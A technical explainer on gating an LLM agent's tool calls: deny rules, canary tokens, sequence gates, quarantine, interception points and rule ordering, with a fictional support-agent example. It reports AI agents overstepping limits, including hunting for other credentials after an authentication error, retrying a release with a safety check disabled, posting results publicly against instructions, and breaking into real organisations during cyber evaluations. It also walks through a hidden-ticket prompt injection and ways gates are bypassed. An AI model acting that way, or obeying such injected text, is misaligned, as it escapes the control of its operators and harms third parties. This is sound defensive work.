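# Gating tool calls by LLM agents: deny rules, canary tokens, sequence gates and quarantine

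## What a tool-call gate is and what it has to stop

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model act through tool calls, for example to look up a record, send a message or pay out money. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named function with given arguments. A tool-call gate is software outside the model that decides whether each call may run. Operators install gates because models do not reliably follow the rules they are given, and because some of the text an agent reads comes from people who want to misdirect it.

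Security research has so far focused more on what goes into the model than on what comes out. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% of them dealt with the input side, such as manipulated prompts, and 4.7% with the action side, where tools run. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1.

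The running example is an invented company whose customer-support agent has six tools. `read_ticket` returns the text of a customer's message, `search_customers` looks up records in the customer database, and `verify_customer` checks that a person is who they claim to be. `read_file` opens internal documents such as the refund policy, `send_email` sends a message, and `issue_refund` pays money back. Ordinary support work needs all six, so the operator cannot make the agent safe just by removing tools.

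### The agent loop

*How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes a cycle in which the model never runs anything itself. For the support agent, the cycle goes as follows.

1. The program around the model sends it the user's message and a list of tools, with the arguments each one takes.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with one or more tool calls. A call to `read_ticket` consists of that name and a small block of structured data holding the ticket number.
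3. The program extracts the name and arguments and runs the matching function, here a query to the ticket system.
4. The program sends the model the whole exchange so far, now including the function's output, and the model produces its next reply.
5. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no further tool call.

A session is one continuous run of this cycle, including its context and history of calls. The gate belongs between steps 2 and 3, when the call exists as data but has not yet run. In step 4, the tool's output enters the same context that holds the operator's instructions, so a ticket written by a stranger ends up beside the company's own rules, and the model works from both. Some tools don't follow this cycle. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished before the developer's program receives any record of them. A gate inside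 that program is then too late to stop them.

### Why a system prompt cannot enforce a limit

A restriction in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation, can't block a tool call. Most models will usually comply with an instruction such as "Never email customer data to an outside address", but it is only more input to the model. The program doesn't check it in step 3, so if the model emits the forbidden call anyway, the program runs the function as it would any other. Ariel Assaraf, head of the monitoring company Coralogix, makes this point in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*: "A system prompt can describe a boundary. It cannot enforce one." Assaraf has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but independent measurements support it.

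*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a simulated airline help desk whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including those that airline policy forbids. The policy existed only as a document the model was told to follow. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, the agent completed 29.6% of tasks correctly, and 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Only 8% of tasks succeeded on all five attempts, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

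The researchers then put four small deterministic checks in front of the tools that change data. Success rose to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with different random seeds reproduced the gain. Nearly all of the gain came from a single check on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. The stronger GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden changes, and the checks raised its success from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that result comes from five runs per task and was not replicated. Neither model is current, and newer ones may well break such rules less often, but that would not guarantee that forbidden changes are blocked. In the same study, the added checks made little difference in a retail simulation whose tools already refused forbidden requests.

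Models also break rules that seem trivial to follow. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under stated constraints, found that models often exceeded limits on how many calls they could make. When GPT-5.1 was allowed to reason at length before acting, it violated limits on particular tools less often but the overall limit more often, possibly because longer deliberation led to more exploratory calls.

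*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested several defences based on better wording on a file-management agent and found that they were model-specific and could be bypassed. Part of the difficulty is that when a passage in the context claims to come from the operator, the model has only the passage itself to judge by, and a forger can write the same words. Software outside the model can check a cryptographic signature instead. In the same experiments, an external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. This result follows from how the check works, so it confirms that the monitor was implemented correctly but does not estimate how well it would handle other kinds of attack.

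### Where harmful calls come from

Most people who build a gate have indirect prompt injection in mind. In this attack, the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, list web pages, documents, emails and screenshots among the carriers, and observe that the exposure is structural because reading such material is the agent's normal work. An injection that may corrupt a chatbot's answer may cause an agent with tools to carry out the hidden instructions.

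Suppose the support agent receives a ticket about a late parcel. Below the complaint is text, hidden from human readers, that tells the agent to collect customer records and email them to an outside address. `read_ticket` returns the whole message, including the hidden text. If the model follows those instructions, its next reply contains a call to `search_customers`, and a later one calls `send_email` with the records in the body. Both calls are well formed, and the agent uses both tools every day. The harm comes from the combination of the email's content, its recipient and the origin of the instructions, so a gate that checks only the tool's name cannot distinguish these calls from legitimate ones.

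An agent can also make a harmful call by mistake, without any attacker. The support agent might find two customers with the same name and refund the wrong one. Sometimes the model overlooks information it has, and sometimes it lacks the information it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is restricted to the personnel department, but neither its name nor the tool's output shows this. Across 60 cases of this type, each of five models committed the violation in 54 to 59. These figures do not measure everyday error rates, because the benchmark deliberately hides the relevant facts and uses a prompt that favours carrying out requests. They do show that a gate sometimes needs information the model lacks, such as the restriction on the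 file or the current status of a recipient.

An agent can also go beyond what it was asked to do in order to finish a task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, calls this overeager behaviour and gives examples from an internal incident log. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a safety check failed before a software release and the agent retried with the check turned off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model told to post its results only to an internal channel also published them on a public site. The support agent would do something similar if `verify_customer` failed and it searched internal files for the missing answers so that it could close the ticket.

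Anthropic adds a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, to the possible causes, but wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Its response in every case is to block the action. A gate can stop a call without diagnosing its cause, but the cause affects which evidence is useful. An injected call can often be recognized by its destination or by where its data came from, whereas a mistaken refund may look ordinary until someone compares it with the order it is supposed to repay.

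### Interception, decision and the four layers

One part of a gate intercepts and holds each call, and the other decides what happens to it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) builds them as separate components. A software library inside the agent's program catches and suspends each call, and a gateway service examines the arguments and returns a verdict. The two parts fail in different ways. AEGIS misses any call made outside the instrumented program, however good its rules are. The gateway wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them legitimate database queries that resembled a known attack pattern.

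Reddy and colleagues define the decision as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database. Their function has two possible values, allow and reject, but practical gates benefit from having four.

- **Allow:** the call runs unchanged.
- **Deny:** the call does not run, and the agent receives a denial message in place of the tool's result.
- **Ask:** the call waits while a person decides.
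- **Transform:** the gate alters the call and runs the altered version, for instance an email with the attachment removed.

The names vary between systems. AEGIS returns allow, block or pending, and Wu and Gong use allow, block or clarify. Asking the user often is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If a gate transforms a call and the model does not learn of the change, the model will continue as though its original call had run.

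A gate can base its decision on four layers. A deny rule blocks every tool call that matches a stated tool name, argument or condition. For the support agent, one rule might block `send_email` whenever the recipient is not the customer who opened the ticket. A canary token is a planted string, credential or record with no legitimate use, so its appearance in a call is a sign of trouble. The company could add a fictitious customer to its database, and an outgoing email containing that customer's details would suggest that someone was copying records in bulk.

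A sequence gate uses the earlier calls in a session to decide whether to allow the next one. For example, it could refuse `issue_refund` until `verify_customer` has succeeded. Quarantine restricts or freezes a whole session, including its credentials and effects, after a sign of compromise. If the fictitious customer appears in an email, the support agent might keep `read_ticket` but lose `send_email` and `issue_refund` until a person reviews the session.

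### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a mechanism comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force on how users with different security clearances could share one computer when some of them might be hostile. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. A tool-call gate is close to a reference monitor in which an agent's session replaces the program and tools replace the data and devices. Anderson set three requirements for the reference monitor.

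The mechanism must always be invoked. If some calls skip the check, the code that makes those calls becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can edit the rules does not need to evade them. In the running example, no tool available to the agent may write to the gate's configuration. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for the builder to ensure that its analysis and testing are complete. Anderson's counterexample was a commercial operating system of the time whose supervisor ran mostly with its memory checks suspended. Treating the supervisor as the security mechanism did not help, because with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze and test completely.

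Current designs still claim these properties. The gate in *Causality Laundering* (2026) is the only path between the model and its tools, runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and applies four layers of deterministic rules that its builders can test one at a time. *Agenra* (2026) goes further on the last property by providing machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core. A judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's proposed call is acceptable, lacks that property in Anderson's sense because nobody can test its behaviour completely. It may still be useful for questions that fixed rules cannot express.

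Even a monitor that satisfies all three demands enforces only the policy it is given, and it cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory supplies a wrong address, and the message goes to the wrong place even though the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates automatically, adds a verification step before enforcement because a mechanism without judgment will carry out a defective rule exactly as written. In the file-management experiments, the external monitor let no deletion through outside the agent's permitted scope, but files within that scope were lost in 31 of 42 trials that misused permissions the agent legitimately held.

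### Two measures of error

A gate can let through a harmful call or block a legitimate one, and a useful evaluation measures both kinds of error. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their forbidden effect. The malicious ticket succeeds only if customer records reach the outside address. If the gate blocks `send_email`, the attack has failed, even though the model followed the hidden text. Attempted calls can far outnumber completed ones. In one category of tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted prohibited calls at a rate of 82% in an environment that blocked them.

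A low attack success rate also covers only the attacks that were tested. AEGIS stopped all 48 attacks in a suite that its developers assembled, and they acknowledge that unfamiliar variants may get past it. Anderson had already pointed out that if a team hired to break into a system fails, the system's security remains unknown.

The benign task failure rate is the share of legitimate tasks that fail because the gate interfered. Agents also fail many tasks without a gate, so the fair comparison is with the same agent ungated. This measure differs from the share of harmless calls that the gate blocks, which developers publish more often. If a gate wrongly blocks a fraction *p* of harmless calls and a task takes *n* calls, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, assuming that the errors are independent. At the 1.2% that Yuan and colleagues measured, a task of 20 calls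 would meet a wrongful block about 21% of the time. In practice errors cluster, as with their six similar database queries, so some kinds of task would be blocked far more often than others. A wrongful block does not always make the task fail, because the agent may find another way to complete it.

Reducing either wrongful blocks or missed actions tends to increase the other. Anthropic's coding agent uses a judge model in two stages, a quick filter tuned to err towards blocking and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions. Adding the review cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed actions to 17%.

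## Placing the gate so that every call passes through it

Whether the gate meets Anderson's first requirement, that the mechanism must always be invoked, depends mainly on where the operator puts it. A call to `send_email` passes through several pieces of software before a message leaves the company. The agent program forwards the call to a tool server, the program that implements the mail function. The tool server then uses its machine's operating system to send a request over the network to the mail provider.

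An operator can intercept the call at any of these stages. An early gate can base its decision on the tool's name and the conversation, but it relies on the agent program to submit every call. Very little can bypass a later gate, but that gate can base its decision only on files and network requests.

| Interception point | What it observes | What it misses | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
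| Hook inside the agent program | Tool name, arguments, conversation so far | Tools that nobody connected to the hook; what a tool's own code does | Anyone who can change the program, its libraries or its settings |
| Gateway in front of tool servers | Name and arguments of every call sent to those servers | Tools built into the agent program; what a server does after accepting a call | The gateway's administrators |
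| Network proxy | Destination of each request, and its content if the proxy decrypts it | Changes to local files; the tool call behind a request | Whoever controls the network settings |
| Operating-system boundary | File, process and network operations, whatever code caused them | The business meaning of an operation; events on other machines | The machine's administrators, or code that escapes its isolation |

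### A hook inside the agent program

AEGIS, by Yuan and colleagues, intercepts calls inside the agent program. Its library modifies the software kits of 14 agent frameworks while they run, so the developer only needs to add two lines of code. A separate gateway service then checks every string in a call's arguments against 22 patterns of known attacks. When the service classifies a call, the content of the arguments takes precedence over the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding name does not lower the call's risk rating.

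A hook's weakness is that somebody has to install it on every path. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined the default paths in three well-known agent-building kits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that they leave authorization to the developer. In the accompanying demonstration, a framework without an added check made an unauthorized payout from a mock payment system, while a guarded version denied the identical call. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) warns that if the developer forgets to wrap even one tool, calls to that tool silently bypass this kind of gate.

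A developer can also put a check where some calls skip it. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, describes two places for custom checks. A `PreToolUse` hook also runs for calls that the program would approve automatically, and its denial holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts. A `canUseTool` callback runs only if no earlier step has settled the call. If the support company writes its refund limit into the callback and later adds `issue_refund` to the list of pre-approved tools, refunds will skip the callback and the limit will no longer apply.

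Hooks of this type don't check what a tool's code does once it is running. In the same kit, a deny rule on a directory stops the agent's file tools and some shell commands from writing there, but a script that the agent starts can still change those files. The support agent has no tool for running scripts, so this gap would exist only if someone added one.

### A gateway in front of the tool servers

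The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agent programs find and call tools provided by other programs. When an agent program connects to a tool server, it receives a list of the server's tools, with a description and the expected arguments for each. It then sends the model's calls to the server, which runs them. Microsoft, whose Agent Governance Toolkit checks whether each call is permitted, points out that the protocol has no such check built in. A single gateway between agent programs and tool servers can perform this check for agents built on different frameworks.

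A gateway can also remove tools from the list before the model receives it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents made unauthorized calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restricted them. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the rates to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and filtering the list at the proxy lowered them to zero. Filtering alone would not stop the malicious ticket, because support work needs all six tools.

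The current version of the protocol requires each web request to carry the tool's name in its header, so a gateway can authorize calls without parsing the message body (Model Context Protocol project, 2026). The name is enough to block a tool outright, but a gateway that restricts email recipients still has to parse the body, because the recipient is one of the call's arguments. The release also removed the protocol's own session identifier. Servers that need continuity can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. A gate that tracks a session's history should get the session identifier from the agent program instead, since a misdirected model could pass back the wrong handle.

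### A network proxy

A network proxy relays outgoing traffic and can refuse a request. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only relays it can inspect little beyond the destination. In *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), the proxy decrypts each request, which it can do because the agent's virtual machine trusts the proxy's certificate. A firewall rule redirects all outbound traffic to the proxy, even from programs that are not configured to use it.

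The support company would need the proxy to decrypt traffic, because a legitimate reply to a customer and an email full of stolen records both go to the same mail provider, and the recipient appears only in the content of the request. Traffic leaving the machine where the tool runs must also pass through the proxy. If another company hosts the mail tool, a proxy around the agent program can inspect the request to that company but not the email the company then sends.

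### The operating-system boundary

A program can open files, start other programs or use the network only through system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) intercepts these calls before the system executes them and adds a proxy for network traffic. Fixed rules and stored verdicts decide the common cases. A judge model decides the rest based on how necessary the operation is for the task and how safe it is.

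One attack in the AgentBouncer evaluation uses a tool that checks a software patch, as it claims to, but also silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The call and its output look normal, so a monitor that examines only those would miss the deletion. A rival defence that watches system events detected the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent completed its task.

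AgentBouncer reduced the success rate of 340 attacks on coding agents from 99.41% to 10.59%. The attacks used injected prompts, malicious tools, and harmful scripts or tests planted where the agent would run them. When there was no attack, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. Some attacks still succeeded because a gate can inspect every call and still misjudge some of them.

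Actions are harder to judge at the system boundary because system calls reveal little about their purpose, a problem Hempel and colleagues call a semantic gap. A refund appears there as an encrypted web request, so a rule such as "no refund before verification" would have to reconstruct both the refund and the verification from network traffic. Hempel and colleagues regard checks at the tool interface and at the system boundary as complementary. For the support agent, that suggests putting the business rules in a gateway and using the firewall to block any outbound traffic that bypasses it.

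### Kairos and its assumptions

Hempel and colleagues place their monitor around the agent's whole virtual machine. Files in the working directory pass through one channel, network requests through another, and the user's task and the agent's answer through a control channel. The monitor does not need to distinguish between tool calls, shell commands and scripts, because their effects all reach it as the same file and network operations.

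The design offers three guarantees. Every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible until the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that three assumptions are true:

- The mediated channels are the only channels to the outside.
- The company that provides the model does not collude with the attacker, because the monitor lets traffic to that company through. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove this assumption.
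- The host computer and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly.

The guarantees do not cover whether the monitor releases the right effects. Under a written policy, the monitor refuses what the operator has forbidden, releases effects whose destination and other steering values come from trusted sources, and defers the rest to a judge model or a person. While a decision is pending, the monitor keeps file changes in a separate layer and holds back requests that would change something elsewhere, and the agent continues with a stand-in reply. This part of the design also assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise where a value came from.

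On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, against 82.7% without a defence. This experiment tested the policy and the judge but not the boundary, because AgentDojo's tools exist only in the test program's memory. An adapter turned each simulated call into an event for the monitor. Each event contained the tool's name and arguments, and the policy specified which argument of each tool was the destination. A monitor at a real boundary would receive only file operations and network requests.

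### Delay

Interception takes little time at any of the four points. AEGIS added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call on a local installation, and 1% of calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Microsoft reports that evaluating typical rules took less than a millisecond in its own small benchmark, which leaves out the time needed to reach a separate gateway. Kairos added about 1.2 milliseconds per network request and 1.9 per file operation. A model usually takes a second or more to produce its next reply, so a user would not notice these delays.

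Judging a call can take much longer than intercepting it. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to the average task, even though its rules and stored verdicts settle most decisions without the judge model. AEGIS pauses the agent for up to five minutes when it asks a person to decide. A builder with a tight time limit would therefore save more time by settling more calls with fixed rules than by moving the interception point, which would save only milliseconds.

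### Keeping the gate and the credentials out of reach

A gate that shares a process or a disk with the agent's tools is only as safe as those tools. Joos and Pradel run untrusted tools in one container and keep AgentBouncer and the agent program outside it, so a malicious tool cannot switch the monitor off. A developer's own computer lacks this separation, so the monitor needs rules that deny access to its files.

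Credentials should also be kept separate from the agent's program. If the support agent's program holds the password for the payment service, any code that reads the password can issue refunds without passing the gate. This can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's incident log describes a coding agent that went looking for other credentials after an authentication error. It is safer for the gateway or the tool server behind it to hold the password, so that a call that bypasses the gate fails to authenticate.

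*Stop Means Stop* achieves a similar effect by restricting network access. If the operator runs each tool process inside a restricted network environment, the operating system blocks outside connections from any tool that somebody forgot to wrap. The mistake then causes a visible error instead of an unnoticed leak. Shared files, shared memory and messages between programs on the same machine still need their own controls.

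### Failing closed

A gate fails closed if it blocks the call when it errs, times out or cannot decide. Kairos treats a failed request to its judge model or an unparseable reply as a refusal. AEGIS searches arguments up to 32 levels deep and flags the call as suspicious if anything lies deeper, because it has not examined the whole call.

The same principle applies to cases that the builder did not foresee. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) assigns every known kind of action to one checkpoint, denies all other kinds, and treats data without a recorded origin as untrusted. A numerical limit can fail open because, in most programming languages, a comparison with an invalid number is false. A rule that blocks refunds above 100 euros would therefore let an invalid amount through. The gate in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* denies such amounts explicitly.

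A gate that fails closed can reduce availability. When it breaks down, the support desk cannot send emails or pay refunds until someone repairs it, so the gate needs the same backup and monitoring as the payment service.

### Binding the decision to the exact call

A gate may approve one call while a slightly different one runs. The arguments can change between the check and the execution, or an old approval can serve for a new call. To prevent this, the gate can issue a token with each approval, and the tool server can refuse any call that arrives without a matching one. A typical token contains a keyed hash, a short code that only a holder of the secret key *k* can compute:

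*t* = HMAC(*k*, session, tool, arguments, expiry time, nonce)

HMAC is a standard method for computing message authentication codes, and the nonce is a random value that the gate uses once. Before running a refund, the server recomputes the code from the call it received. If the approved refund was 40 euros and the amount in the call is now 400, the codes differ and the server refuses the call. The server also records each nonce, so a second use of the same token fails.

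*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Jun Wen Leong, August 2026, corrected in October) tested external token checks on a file-deletion tool. Each token covered a permitted scope, such as one directory, rather than one exact call. When the agent's context contained a forged instruction, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. No deletion ran without a token, and the check rejected all 452 reused tokens.

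Leong cautions that these are not end-to-end results. The attempt rates describe the models, and no deletion could go through without a token because the check rejects every call that lacks one. The zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 is not evidence about the gate, which had no calls to reject. All the replays came immediately and within a single process, so the test did not cover several copies of a gate that must share one record of used tokens. It also did not cover simultaneous requests or stolen keys.

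A later sandbox experiment in the same study applied the gate's decisions to real files. The gate compared each token with the path in the model's own call and denied all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted directory. In 34 of those attempts, the path was inside the directory but linked to a place outside it, so a check of the path's text alone would have allowed them. A gate should therefore resolve a reference to the object the tool will act on. For a refund, that means looking up which account the order number belongs to.

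*Agenra* marks an approval as used before the tool runs. If it waited until the tool had finished, two simultaneous calls could both pass on one approval. In the current version of MCP, a server can also answer a call by asking for more information, and the agent program then repeats the call with the answers attached. The gate should check the repeated call as a new one, because its content has changed.

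Exact binding takes time if a judge model has to examine every call, so AgentBouncer relaxes it. Its judge can extend an approval from one file to a whole directory, including files the judge never considered.

### Channels that nobody covered

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that, across six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The models were told to break into a fictional target, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. One model published a malicious package to a public software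 registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

Google had similar incidents, which Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, also attributes to a misconfiguration by a testing partner. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies*, reports that in one case the model repeatedly guessed passwords to get in.

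These incidents did not test a tool-call gate, because Anthropic had deliberately left out the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in its public products. They do show how much a gate's effectiveness depends on the channel it controls. Breaking into computers was the assigned task, so a gate that examined only the agent's commands might well have approved them. A proxy that allowed connections only to the exercise's own machines would have stopped the same commands at the network. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths before the tests began among the measures that could have helped.

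Even when a boundary exists, it can have a flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's open connection with an earlier incident at OpenAI, in which models reached the internet through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Kairos' guarantees would not cover an attack of that kind, because they exclude escapes from the virtual machine.

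An operator can look for such gaps by listing every path from the agent to an outside effect and noting which mechanism checks it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating system's kernel. Its developer had claimed that the gate covered all 123 paths, but withdrew the claim after a new count on the running system found 59 paths, of which the gate mediated 43.

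## Writing the allow and deny rules

The support agent's gate needs rules that allow ordinary support work but block an email full of customer records or a refund the company does not owe. The operator should first decide what happens to a call that no rule covers, because that default determines which rules are needed.

### Calls that no rule mentions

Under default-allow, the gate runs every call that no deny rule matches. Under default-deny, it blocks every call that no allow rule matches. The agent gateway sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses default-deny. As AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains, each rule in its policy language, Cedar, either permits or forbids, and the gateway combines them as follows for a call *c*:

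allow(*c*) = (at least one permit rule matches *c*) and (no forbid rule matches *c*)

Under default-allow, only the second condition remains.

The choice between default-allow and default-deny matters most when something changes, such as when a routine update adds a `forward_thread` tool to the company's mail server. With default-allow, the support agent can immediately forward customer correspondence, even though nobody decided that it should. With default-deny, it can't use the tool until someone writes a rule allowing it. Default-deny also makes a forgotten rule easier to notice, because a legitimate task fails and somebody complains. With default-allow, a forgotten deny rule may go unnoticed until an attacker triggers the call or the model makes it by mistake.

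Default-allow suits agents whose work nobody can list in advance. A coding agent may need thousands of commands, so its allow list would never be complete. Each gap would either break a task or interrupt the user with an approval prompt, and users who see many prompts approve nearly all of them. The support agent has six tools and a narrow job, so its allow list is short and default-deny causes few of these problems.

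Some products let the operator choose the default for calls that no rule matches. In the *Tool Permission Guardrail* of LiteLLM, a proxy that passes requests to many companies' models, one configuration line sets the default to allow or deny. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, also sells an agent with a more graded default. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the agent labels each call as safe, destructive or unknown, and a "safety mode" determines what happens to unmatched calls. The `strict` mode asks the user about all of them, and `autonomous` runs all of them. Both `balanced` and `restricted` run safe calls without asking, but `balanced` asks about the rest and `restricted` denies them.

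A list of allowed tools does not always deny the rest by default. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, the `allowed_tools` setting approves the listed tools in advance but leaves the others available. In the mode that skips permission prompts, an agent whose list contains only the file-reading tool can still run shell commands and edit files. Anthropic recommends combining the list with a mode called `dontAsk`, which denies any call that would otherwise prompt for approval. Calls that never needed approval, such as reading files in the working directory, still run. An operator can test the default by having the agent call a tool that no rule covers.

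The default also covers only what the gate evaluates. An MCP server can offer documents, which the protocol calls resources, as well as tools. AWS's gateway applies its policies to tools but always allows requests for resources, according to *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. If the support company offered its internal documents as resources instead of through `read_file`, no rule would restrict which ones the agent could open.

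### Rules on names, arguments and current state

The simplest rule matches only the tool's name. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes one rule that disables a faulty refund tool while the other tools keep working, and another that forbids everything, as an emergency stop. Name rules work well for tools that an agent should never use. The support agent needs all six of its tools at least some of the time, so its rules have to check more than the name.

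A rule can check a tool call's arguments, for example to allow small refunds and deny large ones. In an AWS example, only an employee called John may issue refunds, and only of 500 dollars or less. The accompanying Cedar rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. This error is on the safe side, but the opposite error would allow a refund that should be refused. A test at the exact limit would catch either. OpenAI's *Rules*, the guide to command rules in its coding agent Codex, explains that a rule's author can include tests as examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file.

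In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule on a parameter never matches a call that omits that parameter, so a deny rule that lists forbidden values would let the call through. The tool would then fill in a default value that nobody checked. An allow rule can prevent this by requiring the argument to be present and its value to be on an approved list. AWS illustrates both requirements with a shipping tool that accepts only three countries and an order tool that needs an address.

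A tool call's arguments often don't contain the fact that determines whether it should be allowed. A call to refund 40 euros on order 5512 looks the same whether the customer paid yesterday or has already been refunded. To tell these cases apart, the gate has to read the order's current record. Cedar rules can't do this alone, because they depend only on who is calling, which tool and gateway are involved, and what the call contains. The operator would have to add the lookup in a hook or in the refund tool.

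The gate should read that record from the company's own systems, because the conversation may contain a false version of it. In one task from the airline study by Reddy and colleagues, a user gives the agent false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. With a check that read the booking from the database, the agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Without the check, it did so in at most one run out of 16. A rule can also depend on which calls the agent has already made. A later section covers the problems such rules raise.

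### When two rules match the same call

Claude Code checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule covers every command that begins with `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud, and an allow rule covers `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks the listing command. To permit it, an operator has to replace the broad deny rule with narrower ones.

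This order lets several people restrict the same agent without reading each other's rules. If a company's administrators deny a command, a developer cannot restore it with an allow rule in a project's settings. Exceptions for file paths are possible, but they must be in the same settings source as the deny rule, so the same person normally wrote both. The one way around the order is a "mod", a type of extension that users can install. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the user has logged in through an organization's plan. An operator who relies on deny rules therefore also has to control what people install.

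Docker's agent also checks deny rules first, but it checks allow rules before ask rules. Suppose a developer allows every command that begins with `git`, the standard version control program, and adds an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared repository. The agent then requests `git push origin main`.

| | Claude Code | Docker's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order of checks | deny, ask, allow | deny, allow, ask |
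| First rule that matches | ask before `git push` | allow `git` |
| Result | The user has to confirm | The upload runs without a prompt |

In Docker's agent, an ask rule has no effect on calls that an allow rule covers. Docker advises narrowing or removing the allow rule where confirmation matters. Any active safety mode other than `strict` or the older default also overrides ask rules in the agent's configuration file. A developer could therefore lose the confirmation after moving from Claude Code to Docker's agent, even if every rule was copied correctly.

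Codex finds every rule that matches and applies the most restrictive decision, so nobody needs to remember an order of checks. With the same two rules, it would ask before the upload, as Claude Code does. For a support agent that should refund small amounts freely and ask about large ones, either Claude Code's order or Codex's method would work. With Docker's order, the operator would have to put the refund limit in the allow rule.

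### Rules that match the text of a command

Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs commands typed as text. One line can contain several commands, so a rule that matched only the start of the line would miss the rest. Claude Code therefore splits a compound command and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is approved, and a single part that matches a deny rule blocks the whole line. If a developer has allowed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the line `npm test && git push` still needs approval for `git push`.

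OpenAI's Codex splits scripts more cautiously, separating only simple chains of plain words. It treats a script with variables, redirections or loops as one unit, so an allow rule for a command inside the script does not approve the script.

Claude Code also applies allow rules more narrowly than deny rules where a match is uncertain. For example, a symbolic link is a file name that leads to a different file. When the agent opens a file through one, an allow rule applies only if both the link and the real file match it, but a deny rule applies if either does. Other gates can follow the same principle, since a mistaken match then usually causes a prompt or a failed task rather than a leak.

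Even careful matching checks only the text of a command, which does not fully determine its effect. Different commands can perform the same operation, and the same command can do different things depending on the files and settings of the machine where it runs. Anthropic states that a deny or ask rule on shell commands covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile. Docker says its whole permission system helps prevent accidents but does not protect against an untrusted agent. Both companies recommend a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can reach however the command is written.

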